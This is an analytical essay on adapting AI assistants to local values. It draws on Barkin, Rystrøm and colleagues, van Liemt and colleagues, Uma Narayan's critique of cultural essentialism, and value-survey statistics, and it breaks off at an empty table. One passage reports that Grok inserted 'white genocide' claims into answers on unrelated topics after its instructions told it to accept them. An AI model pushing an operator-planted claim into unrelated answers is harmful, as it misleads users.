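# Cultural essentialism and parochialism in the localization of AI

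## Why are AI systems adapted to local values?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which have learned from enormous quantities of text which words tend to follow which. American companies build most of the well-known assistants, and people all over the world use them. Localization means changing how such a system behaves for a particular country, language or community. It may change the language of the answers, the limits on what the system will discuss, or the values its advice expresses.

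Developers have reason to adapt an AI system's values as well as its language, because an assistant built in one place and used everywhere can carry its makers' norms into societies that do not share them. This is a form of parochialism, which means judging everyone by the concerns and norms of one's own circle. Adapting the assistant to "local values" addresses this problem but can introduce cultural essentialism, which treats a culture as a bounded, uniform and unchanging whole that determines what its members value.

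### Why an assistant always has defaults

Developers cannot avoid giving an AI assistant defaults, which are what it says or does when the user has stated no preference. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking what food they can get at a football game. An American would probably answer hot dogs and nachos, while someone in Japan might mention gyoza and yakisoba, and the two may not have the same sport in mind. If the assistant replies "hot dogs", its answer presupposes a country. Having it list the food of six countries or ask where the game is would also be a default, because the developer would have decided that a long answer or a delay is better than a guess. Developers can choose defaults well or badly, and can make them easy to override.

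*AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (Barkin, 2026) opens with a friend of Barkin's in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. ChatGPT replied in faultless Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years, reads this as American advice in Indonesian words, since consensus and family harmony tend to matter more in Indonesian social life. Advice to be patient and talk to the elders would also have relied on default values, though different ones.

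### Parochialism in care and in design

The charge of parochialism has a history in care ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships and dependence rather than from rights and rules. *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care* (Tronto, 1987) pointed out that people care more for those who are emotionally, physically and "even culturally" closer to them, so an ethic of care could become a defence of caring only for one's own family, friends, group or nation. Because such an ethic starts from the wish to preserve existing relationships, it has little basis for asking whether they deserve to be preserved, and people are likely to favour their own relationships and any that resemble them. Tronto granted that Kantian ethics avoids this problem by assuming that all human beings have equal worth. She concluded that an ethic of care needs a social and political theory,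 including an account of how institutions could widen the boundaries of people's caring. Her later book *Moral Boundaries* (1993) treats care politically, as a central activity of human life whose importance society degrades in order to keep the privileged in power.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* reports that critics, including Tronto, accused the philosopher Nel Noddings in particular of parochialism. Noddings had described the obligation to care as moving outward in concentric circles, strongest towards people near enough to respond. She later accepted a stronger duty to care about distant people, but still held that nobody can look after all of them.

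Unlike Noddings's carer, who on the critics' reading neglects distant people, a parochial designer serves them, but with advice that suits the designer's own neighbours. The designer may wish every user well and not realise that "communicate directly" is a norm of some societies rather than plain good sense. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (2023) offers a link between these two kinds of parochialism. It discusses moral distance, the idea that people behave less ethically towards those they do not see, and counts cultural distance, along with distance in space and time, among the kinds that AI creates.

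The ways models acquire these norms are fairly well understood. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, name two: companies train their models on predominantly English text, and they typically employ American crowd workers to rate the models' answers. According to Barkin, about 89.7 percent of the training text of Meta's LLaMA 2 was English, and Arabic, the fifth most spoken language in the world, makes up under 1 percent of large training datasets.

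The default culture of language models is only loosely "American", since many Americans have little share in it. In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, a lecture on whose culture ends up inside language models, Zuckerman (2025) describes the writers of the training text as Wikipedia editors, bloggers of the 2000s, forum users, journalists and academics. His own blog ranks 42,458th among the sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text, which he finds uncomfortably high. He also cites the finding that the filters developers use to clean such text disproportionately remove African American Vernacular English and posts by queer people.

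Audiences can reinterpret foreign media when they know where it comes from. In a study by the anthropologist Brian Larkin, which Barkin discusses, Muslim viewers in the Nigerian city of Kano reread Bollywood films through an Islamic moral lens, knowing that the films were Indian. AI advice that arrives in the user's own language and in an attentive tone has no visible origin, and Barkin thinks that people will take it as shared common sense. That seems partly right, although his own friend did notice the advice's foreign origin.

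### How far unadapted models lean West

Early studies of the question mostly tested models in English. Zuckerman describes one by his colleague Mohammad Atari, who asked a set of models questions from the World Values Survey, a recurring international survey, and found their answers skewed towards those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Tao and colleagues (2024) also worked mainly in English. Such work could not show how models respond to people writing in other languages, such as a Dane writing in Danish.

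To test that, Rystrøm and colleagues took topics from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which together cover 92 countries, and calculated what share of each population was in favour of each topic. They then prompted six models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine ten random people giving their views on a topic, and calculated the share of those imagined people in favour. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only clue to where the user lived. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between the two sets of shares, which is 1 if the imagined and real populations put the topics in the same order of support and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The researchers collected 300 replies for each combination of model and language, of which between 111 and 299 were usable.

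A model counted as US-centric in a language if its answers matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where people speak that language natively. All six models were US-centric in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese. In Danish, the later models leaned less toward American opinion than the earlier ones.

Better performance in a language did not always come with better alignment. The two rose together in all four languages for Google's Gemma models, but only in English for OpenAI's models, whose alignment in Dutch fell as performance improved.

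The best alignment any model reached was about 0.4. The real populations in the study mostly correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95 (on a slightly different measure), so even a US-centric model matched Americans poorly. This is partly due to noise, since the models' stances shifted when the researchers reworded a question. A model's self-consistency also predicted its alignment better than its language skills did. Some of what looks like foreign values in these results may therefore not reflect stable values.

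In an April 2026 study, van Liemt and colleagues used answers from Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea to an open question about which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture people consider most important. They sorted the answers into eleven facets, such as cuisine, religious rituals and architecture, and computed each facet's share of the mentions. They then did the same with 425 replies about each country from each of three models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched local answers less closely as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend.

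The three models made almost the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97. The researchers take this as evidence of a shared bias in the training data, something like a tourist's view of every country. But at least part of the similarity can be explained by how evenly the models spread their answers. People concentrated on architecture and physical places, which took 45 percent of mentions on average, while the models' long, encyclopedic answers touched on nearly everything. An even spread over eleven facets gives each about 9 percent, so any three models that spread their answers evenly will miss the survey figures in the same way, whatever the bias in their training data. The ranking of the models also deserves caution, since the researchers work at Google and used Gemini models to do the sorting. The study measures which parts of a culture come up, not moral values.

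Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies. Barkin's more recent trials with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest the same pattern, though his article gives no counts. His most telling example is the Indonesian word *malu*, which is often translated as "shame" but which anthropologists describe as closer to an awareness of one's place among other people. The models could describe this social meaning when asked to define the word, but they did not apply it by default. Given a scenario that merely used the word, all three treated *malu* as a private emotion to manage through self-reflection and confidence.

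### How developers localize a model

If the knowledge is already in the model, the easiest way to draw it out is with an instruction. Developers attach a system prompt, which users normally do not see, to every conversation. It can prescribe a personality, forbid certain statements or describe the expected audience, and a developer can change it in an afternoon. It can also produce unwanted replies, as Zuckerman shows with Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025, users who asked Grok about unrelated matters got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Grok's instructions told it to accept. Zuckerman argues that Musk's programmers resorted to such instructions because the values a model absorbs in training are so hard to change. He assumes that they tried retraining first, which is plausible, but he does not document it.

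Profile conditioning is a more specific method, in which the developer gives the model a user's country, age, education or similar traits so that it answers as such a person would. For example, a researcher might prompt it to answer as an 85-year-old Danish woman. Rystrøm and colleagues avoided the method because real users seldom state their nationality or age. A commercial product would therefore have to infer the profile, and language is only a rough guide. A user writing in Danish is probably from Denmark, but one writing in Portuguese could be from Portugal or Brazil, where people answer surveys differently. Conditioning also risks homogenization, in which the model's answers for different members of a group vary less than the members' own answers do.

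Further training adapts a system more deeply because it alters the model itself. SEA-LION, for Southeast Asia, and Kan-LLaMA, for the Indian language Kannada, start from American models and add vocabulary and cultural material. Barkin maintains that their core logic stays American, but he offers no measurement for this, and the gains that Rystrøm and colleagues found across the Gemma models suggest that the starting point does not fully determine the result. The supply of text is a firmer limit. Zuckerman counts Indonesian, which has some 200 million speakers, among the languages with too little online material to contribute much to a large model.

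Other developers leave the model unchanged and add a separate content filter that blocks certain requests or answers in a given country. A filter can make a product comply with local law, but it does not change the advice it lets through. Its accuracy also depends on how well it processes the language. Meta has built a hate-speech detector on a model trained on more than a hundred languages, and that model performs better in languages with more text online. Zuckerman expects that such a detector would do worse in Burmese, and that its mistakes would then affect which Burmese text exists for training the next model.

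A country or company can also build its own model. The main examples are the Chinese models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Asked about a disagreement at work, they tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing to preserve harmony, whereas Western models recommend a direct, private correction. Building a model removes the American default for those who can afford it and whose language has enough text. But the Chinese models replace it with a default that somebody in China chose or inherited, and some Chinese employees would rather speak up.

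### The error that parochialism and essentialism share

Suppose OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to recommend patience and consensus in family disputes when it answers in Indonesian. Barkin's friend would probably be happier with the answer. But another Indonesian might ask the same question because she has tried patience for ten years and wants to know how to set limits with her brother. The unadapted assistant happened to suit her, while the adapted one steers her back towards harmony on the ground that Indonesians value it. In both versions the developer has assigned her a set of values without asking, either its own or those of a typical Indonesian.

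Care ethics has faced similar criticism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a charge of parochialism and a separate charge of essentialism, which is that early versions presented women as morally alike and passed over differences of class, race and sexuality. Both charges describe someone who thinks they know what another person needs before hearing from that person, although parochialism ignores people who are different and essentialism exaggerates a group's distinctness. Tronto's elements of good care include responsiveness, which means considering the position of others as they themselves see it. An unadapted assistant fails to do this, and so does one localized on what Uma Narayan, a philosopher and critic of cultural essentialism, calls the package picture of cultures, in which each culture is sealed off from the others and has its own distinct contents.

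Developers cannot interview every user before an assistant gives its first answer, so they have to guess what users value. The mistake is to treat that guess as knowledge of the person. If an assistant advises the Indonesian woman to keep the peace, but changes its advice as soon as she explains about the ten years, its wrong guess has done her little harm. If it has been instructed that Indonesians put family harmony first, her explanation may not be enough to change its advice.

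## What is cultural essentialism, in Uma Narayan's account?

An instruction telling an AI assistant that Indonesians put family harmony first relies on an idea of what a culture is. In the late 1990s, Uma Narayan argued that the usual idea is mistaken. Narayan studied philosophy in Bombay and Pune, moved to the United States for graduate school and teaches at Vassar College. She writes about feminism across borders, particularly whether a woman from one country can criticise the treatment of women in another without repeating what colonial officials used to say. She developed her critique of the usual idea of culture in a book, *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), and two articles, *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998) and *Undoing the 'Package Picture' of Cultures* (2000). The network Women Living Under Muslim Laws (WLUML) reprinted the 2000 article in 2004.

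### From "all women" to "Indian women"

Feminists had already criticised a mistake similar to the one that worried Narayan. Gender essentialism treats women as a single group with the same problems and interests, and in practice it often takes the problems of privileged women to be those of all women. Critics raised this objection to early care ethics, and Chandra Talpade Mohanty raised it to Western feminist writing on the third world in *Under Western Eyes* (1984).

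Mohanty looked mainly at one series of books from the publisher Zed Press. Several of the writers assumed from the start that women everywhere form a group united by powerlessness. They then collected examples of powerless women, which naturally confirmed the assumption. Maria Rosa Cutrufelli, for instance, announced that her analysis would start by stating that all African women are politically and economically dependent. Mohanty wondered whether anyone in 1984 would write a book called "Women of Europe: Roots of Oppression". She accepted "women of Africa" as a description of the women who live on the continent, but she objected to using it as an explanation, as though being an African woman accounted for a particular woman's dependence and nobody had to look at her family, workplace or religious community.

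Mohanty argued that these writers defined women by a shared oppression instead of a shared biological nature, and so still treated them as a uniform group. She argued that they also created a stock figure, the "average third world woman", who is poor, uneducated, bound by tradition and devoted to her family. Compared with this figure, Western women could think of themselves as educated, modern and free to make their own decisions.

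One way to avoid generalizing about "all women" is to pay attention to cultural differences. Narayan shared that aim but thought that many feminists carried it out badly. They began to generalize about "Western women", "Indian women" and "Muslim women" instead, and imagined each of these smaller groups as equally uniform. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, she draws a parallel between gender essentialism and cultural essentialism. A gender essentialist draws a sharp line between men and women and takes the situation of the dominant members on each side as typical. A cultural essentialist draws the line between "Western" and "non-Western" cultures and takes the values of each culture's dominant members as the values of the culture.

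Narayan thinks feminists missed the danger of stressing difference because they were guarding against the opposite fault, imposing sameness on other women. In her 2000 article, she points out that colonial rulers justified their rule by insisting that the colonized were different and inferior, not that everyone was alike. This slightly oversimplifies the history, since some British administrators did want to make Indians more English, but even they assumed a deep difference to begin with.

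### The package picture

Narayan traces the mistake of cultural essentialism to the "package picture", which treats cultures as neatly wrapped packages with sharp edges. She thinks that the packages are badly wrapped and their contents jumbled, and that people with political aims decide what goes into each one. She rejects three assumptions that the picture encourages: that the boundaries between cultures exist independently of anyone drawing them, that everyone obviously belongs to a particular culture, and that each culture simply has certain core values.

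Narayan argues that the labels used to draw boundaries between cultures have histories. The ancient Greeks did not think of themselves as Western, and Americans at first distinguished their culture from that of Europe, although people commonly trace "Western culture" from ancient Greece to the modern United States. Narayan found in the *Shorter Oxford English Dictionary* that English speakers began to use "western" for Europe, as opposed to the "eastern" or "Oriental", around 1600, and she takes the date as a sign of the word's colonial origins. The date is weak evidence for that, but her other examples do not depend on it. The label "Indian culture" is likewise tied to the unification of many territories into British India, and Indian nationalists then used it to demand that the British leave.

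Narayan accepts that people in different places live differently, but she claims that these differences "underdetermine" the boundaries between cultures, so the same facts would fit more than one map. A Muslim trader in Tamil Nadu shares a language with his Hindu neighbours, a religion with a clerk in Lahore and a citizenship with a farmer in Indian Punjab. Which culture he is placed in depends on whether people are sorted by language, religion or citizenship. Elsewhere in the article she goes further and calls cultural labels "arbitrary", which would mean that any map is as good as any other. Her examples do not show that, and her argument needs only that people had a choice about where to draw the lines and had political reasons for choosing as they did.

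To challenge the idea that cultural membership is obvious, Narayan asks readers who think of themselves as members of Western or American culture what they have in common with the millions of other people assigned to the same culture. She also asks whether she shares a culture with every other Indian woman and, if so, what it consists of. Language and religion can't be the answer, because Indian women speak many languages and practice many religions. The best remaining candidates are probably things like citizenship, which reveal little about anyone's values.

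Narayan's denial that core values are given matters more than her other two denials, because a defender of the package picture could accept those and still hold that each culture has a core, just as a mountain has a summit but no exact edge. Narayan claims that people make a value or practice central to a culture through a process she calls historical and political, and that the package picture hides this process by presenting its result as a plain fact. Her criticism depends on her historical examples, and whether it also undermines the idea of a culture is a further question.

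### How colonizers and nationalists came to agree

The largest of those examples is the contrast between "Western" and "Indian" culture. Colonial powers described the West as the home of liberty and equality. Narayan points out that they did so while Western nations were enslaving people, seizing colonies and denying liberty and equality to many of their own subjects, including women. The description bore only a faint resemblance to Western life, and colonial powers used it to justify Western rule over other people.

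The British had called Indian culture "spiritual" to suggest that Indians were not ready for the worldly business of governing themselves. Instead of denying the description, many Indian nationalists accepted it and argued that India's spirituality made its culture distinctive and better than that of the West. The two sides quarrelled bitterly over which culture was superior, but both kept repeating the contrast, so it came to look like common knowledge.

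The contrast between Western and Indian culture harmed women. Feminism in India's *Understanding Uma Narayan's Feminist Theory Of Dislocating Cultures* quotes Narayan's remark that "my culture is better than yours" quarrels between male-dominated colonial governments and male-dominated nationalist movements helped to hide the fact that women were second-class citizens in all of these cultures. The contrast also made liberty and equality seem Western, so an Indian woman who demanded them appeared to be asking for something foreign.

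### Selective labelling

Members of a culture change their practices all the time. Narayan uses the term "selective labelling" for the way people with social power decide which changes count as preserving the culture and which count as betraying it. They present changes they like as leaving the culture's core intact, and changes that threaten their position as attacks on the culture. Narayan observes that the changes they resist often concern the welfare of women.

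Narayan takes an example from *The Circumcision of Women* (1987) by Olayinka Koso-Thomas, a doctor who worked in Sierra Leone. Excision, the cutting away of part of a girl's external genitals, used to come at the end of elaborate initiation rites and a period of training there. Koso-Thomas found that people had given up virtually all of these preliminaries because they no longer had the time, money or social arrangements for them, but they still practised excision and regarded it as crucial to "preserving tradition". Narayan calls this a synecdochic move, after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole.

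The example weakens one common defence of excision, that the community must keep its tradition. Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the community could drop most of the tradition without being accused of betrayal. Loyalty to the past cannot be the whole reason for keeping the cutting, because it would also have been a reason to keep the training. A defender can reply that the cutting was always the essential part and the rest was ceremony. That may be so, but it is a historical claim that needs evidence, and the fact that the cutting outlived the other rites is not evidence for it.

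As an illustration of selective labelling the case is less clean. By Koso-Thomas's account, as Narayan reports it, families dropped the preliminaries because of what they cost. Nobody needs to have sat down and chosen which rites to save. Power enters afterwards, when someone calls the surviving fragment "the tradition" and treats the woman who objects to it as a traitor to the whole. (How far respect for a culture should extend to a practice like this, and what to make of the women who choose it, are questions that Narayan takes up in other work.)

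### How widow-burning came to stand for India

Sati is the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. It is among the first things many people outside India learn about the treatment of Indian women, and many of them would call it an ancient and central tradition, whether they condemn it or try to be understanding. The second chapter of Narayan's *Dislocating Cultures*, "Restoring History and Politics to 'Third-World Traditions'", is about sati. The historian Lata Mani has done the most detailed work on how sati came to be seen as such a tradition, by reading what colonial officials, missionaries and elite Indian men wrote about it in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

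The colonial state was wary of interfering with religion. According to an essay in Worldcrunch, it refused to make new laws about belief, ritual, caste, marriage or inheritance unless someone could show that a present practice violated sacred texts or time-honoured custom. Only religious scholars could show this, pandits for Hindus and maulvis for Muslims. So when British officials wanted to know whether they could forbid sati, they questioned the pandits attached to their courts about scripture. Because they asked mostly about texts, rather than which families burned widows, in which districts, and what the widows' relatives stood to gain, the answers made sati look like a matter of scripture.

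Indians who opposed the practice had to argue on the same ground. The Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy wrote a dialogue between an Advocate and an Opponent of widow-burning. The history centre RRCHNM has put part of the English version, *Translation of a Conference* (November 1818), online. The Advocate opens by expressing surprise that anyone would oppose a custom "long observed in this country". The Opponent answers that all the Hindu scriptures forbid this kind of suicide, and so does "every race of men". The Advocate then quotes ancient sages to prove him wrong.

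The exchange matters for Narayan's argument in two ways. First, both speakers assume, as the colonial state did, that whether widows should burn depends on the meaning of the sacred texts. Second, an Indian writing in Bengali was condemning sati eleven years before the British prohibited it in 1829. He appealed to his own scriptures and to the judgement of all humanity in the same sentence, apparently without feeling he had to choose between them.

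In *Contentious Traditions* (1998), Mani concludes that the women who died by sati were marginal to the debate about it. The men debating it were arguing about the definition of Hindu tradition, the place of ritual in worship, the civilizing missions of empire and church, and the proper reach of the state. She calls the idea of tradition that emerged from the debate specifically colonial, and her work raises the question of how much authority Brahmanical scripture had in Indian life before the British began to consult it. Officials who wanted to ban sati and orthodox Hindus who wanted to keep it disagreed about whether scripture supported it, but their debate gave it a central place in Indian culture, even though most Hindu widows did not die this way.

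In 1978 the American feminist Mary Daly published a chapter entitled "Indian Suttee: The Ultimate Consummation of Marriage" in her book *Gyn/Ecology*. Narayan's chapter is largely a critique of it. She objects that Daly writes about sati as if it had no history or politics, and calls this way of representing third world traditions a "colonialist stance". She adds that not all Western feminists write like this, and that the stance is perhaps even more common among the Western public than among academics.

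Some Indians have also taken up the idea. On 4 September 1987, in the village of Deorala in Rajasthan, eighteen-year-old Roop Kanwar died on the funeral pyre of her husband. They had been married for eight months. Within hours thousands of people were celebrating her as a goddess. Those who defended her death described it as part of a long and glorious tradition of devoted Hindu wives, while other Indians fiercely contested both the practice and the description. More recently, the novelist Amish Tripathi argued in a popular podcast that the British had exaggerated the number of burnings to make Indians look barbaric. Mani replies in *Can We Please Center Women When Discussing Sati?* that Tripathi still follows the terms of the colonial debate, because he treats sati as a question of tradition and as something women freely chose for their own reasons.

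Rachel Dwyer, who reviewed Mani's *Contentious Traditions* for *Times Higher Education*, praised the archival research but would have welcomed an introductory chapter on the practice itself. According to *The Book Review India*, the thesis had critics as well as admirers. A history of the debate can show how sati became an emblem, but it reveals much less about what the burnings meant to the families and districts where they happened, some of which may have revered them long before any official took an interest. This is compatible with Narayan's argument, which requires only that a practice of some Indians became the mark of Indian culture as a whole through a political contest. The evidence for that is good.

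The same thing can happen to a legal dispute. In the Shahbano case of 1985, India's Supreme Court upheld a divorced Muslim woman's claim to lifelong maintenance from her former husband. Many Muslims felt that the court had violated Islamic law and weakened the only legal protection they had as a minority. In *Multiple Mediations*, Mani describes how a question about one woman's maintenance became a contest over how to read scripture and a community's right to run its own affairs, much as the question of widows had in the nineteenth century. She warns that the arguments may not have meant the same thing both times, since different groups can put an old idea to new uses.

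### The charge of "Westernization"

Once people accept that a practice is central to Indian culture, those who defend it can say that an Indian woman who attacks it has become Westernized and no longer speaks as an Indian. The opening chapter of *Dislocating Cultures* deals with this charge.

Part of Narayan's answer is factual. According to Rambles' *Uma Narayan, Dislocating Cultures*, a short review of the book, she disputes both the idea that feminism is solely Western and the assumption that Indian feminists follow a Western model. Indian women have organized against dowry murder and sati because they live with these practices. But this answer is incomplete, because some Indian feminists have benefited from reading Western feminists, and Narayan says she herself learned a great deal from them, both in India and in the United States.

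Narayan's account of selective labelling answers the charge that feminism is foreign to India. Indian nationalists adopted parliaments, railways and the modern state without ceasing to think of themselves as Indian. If foreign origin were the real objection, they would have had to object to these too. People who make the charge apply it to some borrowings and overlook others, so we have to ask why they apply it to feminism. In any case, an idea's origin is a poor test of whether it is right, and an Indian woman's complaint about a beating is no less justified if she found the words for it in an English book.

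Westerners make the charge too, sometimes because they want to be respectful. Mani describes a visit in July 1988 to her acupuncturist in Berkeley, a white American, who asked about her doctoral thesis. She told him it was about the debate on sati in colonial India. He said that Westerners would always struggle to understand such practices but should not judge them by their own values, since sati probably meant something special to Indians. When he asked how she understood it, she put him off by saying it was a long story. He replied that she was of course Westernized, that living in America had probably changed her ideas, and that he wondered what women in India felt about it. He then left the room, leaving Mani furious.

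She saw that any agreement with him would have made her like him and unlike "them". He would have taken an Indian woman's defense of sati as evidence of what Indian women think, but her condemnation of it only as a sign that she was no longer properly Indian. By that standard, no number of Indian women condemning sati could have counted as evidence that Indian women object to it.

Mani found a similar suspicion among third-world intellectuals, who sometimes think colleagues abroad have sold out. She grants that the suspicion is sometimes fair, and that scholars in rich countries work under much better conditions. But she thinks it overgeneralizes, and she notes that people can also sell out without leaving home.

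### The authentic insider

Another response to a woman like Mani is to give her too much authority. The fourth chapter of *Dislocating Cultures* examines three roles that Westerners tend to offer people from the third world, which Narayan calls the emissary, the mirror and the authentic insider. An emissary presents the riches of her culture, and a mirror shows Westerners what the West has done. Westerners treat the authentic insider as the only person who may tell the truth about her culture or criticise it.

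Narayan also objects to treating a woman from India as the final authority on India, though this looks like the reverse of the Westernization charge. It assumes that there is one truth about a culture and that any genuine member knows it, which is the package picture again. It turns third world scholars into suppliers of information for Western audiences, and it suits a kind of multiculturalism that emphasises people's differences. It also excuses Western listeners from learning about the culture and forming their own views.

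When two insiders disagree, a listener who wants to hear from the authentic Indian woman must decide which of the two she is, and he is likely to choose the one who sounds more like the India he already has in mind. The acupuncturist judged a single woman by the same standard.

Someone's experience of a practice still has some value as evidence. Narayan expects outsiders to know what Indian feminists have written before they judge India, but she rejects treating any one person's account as the view of a whole culture.

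### Why some relativism needs the package picture

Cultural relativists hold, roughly, that people should judge a practice only by the standards of its own culture. Many people adopt some version of this view to avoid the colonizers' arrogance. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*, Narayan argues that some forms of relativism "buy into essentialist notions of culture", and so depend on the same picture of culture that the colonizers used.

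The acupuncturist's advice that Westerners should not judge sati, because it had its own significance within Indian culture, rests on several assumptions. Sati must belong to Indian culture as a whole, rather than to some families in some regions at some times. Indian culture must have a standard by which sati is acceptable, and the standard by which a Westerner would condemn it must be foreign to India. Roy's dialogue contradicts all of this, as do the Indians who protested after Roop Kanwar's death. Where Indians disagree, the rule "judge it by Indian standards" gives no answer until someone has decided whose standards are the Indian ones. In practice, those are usually the standards of the dominant group, so a relativist who means to defer to a people ends up deferring to its most powerful members.

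The colonizers described two sealed cultures and ranked them. Like the nationalists, such a relativist accepts that description, but declines to rank the cultures.

This objection does not apply to other forms of relativism. A philosopher might hold that every moral judgement depends on some set of standards, which can belong to a person, a movement or a church as easily as to a country. That view does not require uniform cultures, but it also gives no reason to tell a Western feminist to keep quiet about India, since she and an Indian feminist may well hold the same standards. Narayan undermines the everyday use of relativism to rule out criticism across borders. She does not refute relativism as a theory of morality, and she speaks only of "some forms" of it.

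Narayan gives a similar warning to her fellow postcolonial feminists, who study what colonialism has left behind and often criticise Western feminists for misrepresenting other women. She advises them to be careful with contrasts between "Western" and "Third World" cultures, because critics who say that Western feminists cannot understand third world women may be relying on the contrast they mean to attack.

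### Narayan's remedies

Narayan's account still allows people to discuss cultural practices, but she recommends that they attend to how a practice has varied and changed over time, the range of attitudes members of the culture take towards it, and the political bargaining that alters its meaning. In the case of excision, this would involve finding out what the initiation used to include and who decided that the cutting was the part to keep, and looking for the women and men in Sierra Leone who want to end the practice.

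Narayan also asks people to notice agreement across borders. A Western feminist's values may differ sharply from those of conservatives in her own country and be quite similar to those of a feminist in India. If someone accuses her of imposing Western values on an Indian practice, she can point out that some Indian feminists judge it as she does. Narayan adds that to give this reply, she must know what Indian feminists have actually said. Since they sometimes disagree, she must also use her own critical judgement and cannot leave the decision to a group of insiders.

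This reply answers the accusation of imposing foreign values, but it does not prove that the judgement is correct. A man in Rajasthan who thinks a wife should obey her husband will also find plenty of Americans who agree with him, and their agreement doesn't make him right. Anyone who condemns a practice still has to give reasons, such as its effects on the women who undergo it.

Agreement does not amount to an alliance either. Mohanty insisted that women cannot take sisterhood for granted just because they are women, and must build it through particular political struggles. Mani gives an example from Britain, where the state cited the oppression of women in Indian and Pakistani "culture" to justify immigration controls, the policing of Asian marriages and virginity tests. Black feminists there objected to the state's use of the issue, refused the protection of men in their own communities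 when it came with a defence of practices that oppressed women, and turned down white feminists who wanted to rescue them. They could do all this at once because they did not accept that criticising a practice meant siding with the British state against their communities.

Mani's experience suggests that audiences in different countries receive such criticism differently. When she presented her research on sati in Britain, audiences focused on the colonial part because they recognised those ideas in their own government's policies. In India, people saw the colonial part as a matter for historians. Indians faced pressure from their own state, dominant institutions at home and religious fundamentalists, and for them the politically relevant part of her work was what she said about Indian nationalism. After she spoke about the Shahbano case, most of the discussion was about the practical problem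 of getting Hindu and Muslim women to work together.

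## How far do people in one country share the same values?

Narayan's claim that members of a culture disagree about its values rests on historical cases, such as the fight over sati. A developer who tells an assistant that Indonesians put family harmony first is generalizing about a great many people, and surveys can show how reliable such generalizations tend to be. Survey researchers have estimated how much of the variation in people's values lies between countries rather than within them. Their estimates range from about 4 percent to most of it. Much of this disagreement arises because some studies compare individuals and others compare averages.

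### Splitting the variation in two

Suppose surveyors in two countries of equal size ask people to rate, from 1 to 10, how important it is to avoid open conflict in the family. The average answer is 4 in the first country and 6 in the second. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The mean for both countries together is 5, and each country's average is one point away from it, so the variance between the countries is 1. Suppose also that the standard deviation within each country, which is roughly how far a typical person's answer is from the national average, is 2.5. The variance within countries is the square of that, or 6.25. The total variance is then 7.25, and the share that lies between countries, called the intraclass correlation, is 1/7.25, or about 14 percent.

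If two countries' average scores differ by two points and answers follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the lower-scoring country will give a higher score than a person picked at random from the other about 29 percent of the time. The same gap would look dramatic on a map that coloured countries by their averages. Guessing that a stranger will answer 5, whatever their country, gives a typical error of about 2.7 points, and knowing their country reduces it to 2.5.

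Some of the variation within countries comes from survey errors rather than differences in values. People misread questions or tick any box to finish the interview, which makes compatriots look more different than they are. If such errors produced 2.25 of the 6.25 within countries in the example, the real share between countries would be 1 out of 5, or 20 percent. Compatriots can also mostly agree even when the share between countries is low. If nearly everyone in the world says that family is very important, there is hardly any variation to divide up, and countries can account for almost none of it.

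### What surveys of values have found

Much of the research on national values builds on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who scored each country on several dimensions of value in his 1980 book *Culture's Consequences*. Hofstede acknowledged that country explained only 4.2 percent of the variance in people's answers (Taras, Steel and Kirkman 2016, *Does Country Equate with Culture?*). Other researchers reanalysed his data and got between 1 and 7 percent.

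Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework or a similar one, covering 32 countries and regions. They looked at four dimensions: individualism, masculinity (roughly, valuing competition and success over care and good relationships), discomfort with uncertainty, and power distance (how far people accept inequality of power as normal). Between 16 and 21 percent of the variance in these values lay between countries, and the rest lay within them.

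These percentages leave out disagreement within each sample, because Taras and colleagues had only sample averages to work with. A study of Brazilian managers and a study of Brazilian students would count as two numbers, however much the managers disagreed among themselves. Including that disagreement would probably lower the share of variation between countries further, towards Hofstede's figure. On the other hand, the studies came from different researchers and decades, so some of the remaining spread within countries must come from differences in method, even though Taras and colleagues rescaled the scores to make them comparable.

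They also grouped the samples in other ways. Seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, far more than country did, although country accounted for more of the variance in masculinity (18.5 percent against 12.8). They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They did not test this example directly, but the occupation figures make it plausible. Their claim that economic freedom and corruption also sort people better than country is harder to interpret, because both are scores for a whole country in a given period, so sorting by them amounts to sorting countries into larger groups.

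Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed individual answers from three sources: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359), and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries (84,887). Each source measured values differently. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important.

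Only conformity values, which in Schwartz's scheme include politeness, obedience and honouring one's parents and elders, showed the pattern expected if people within a country shared them and people in other countries did not. Advice about a family dispute involves these values, so Barkin's view that consensus and family harmony tend to matter more in Indonesia may be better supported than most generalizations about national values.

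The newest large study asks which parts of life vary by country. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated the between-country share for 243 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which 87,882 people in 59 countries had answered. Twenty judges sorted the questions by topic, and the average shares came out like this:

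| Topic | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|
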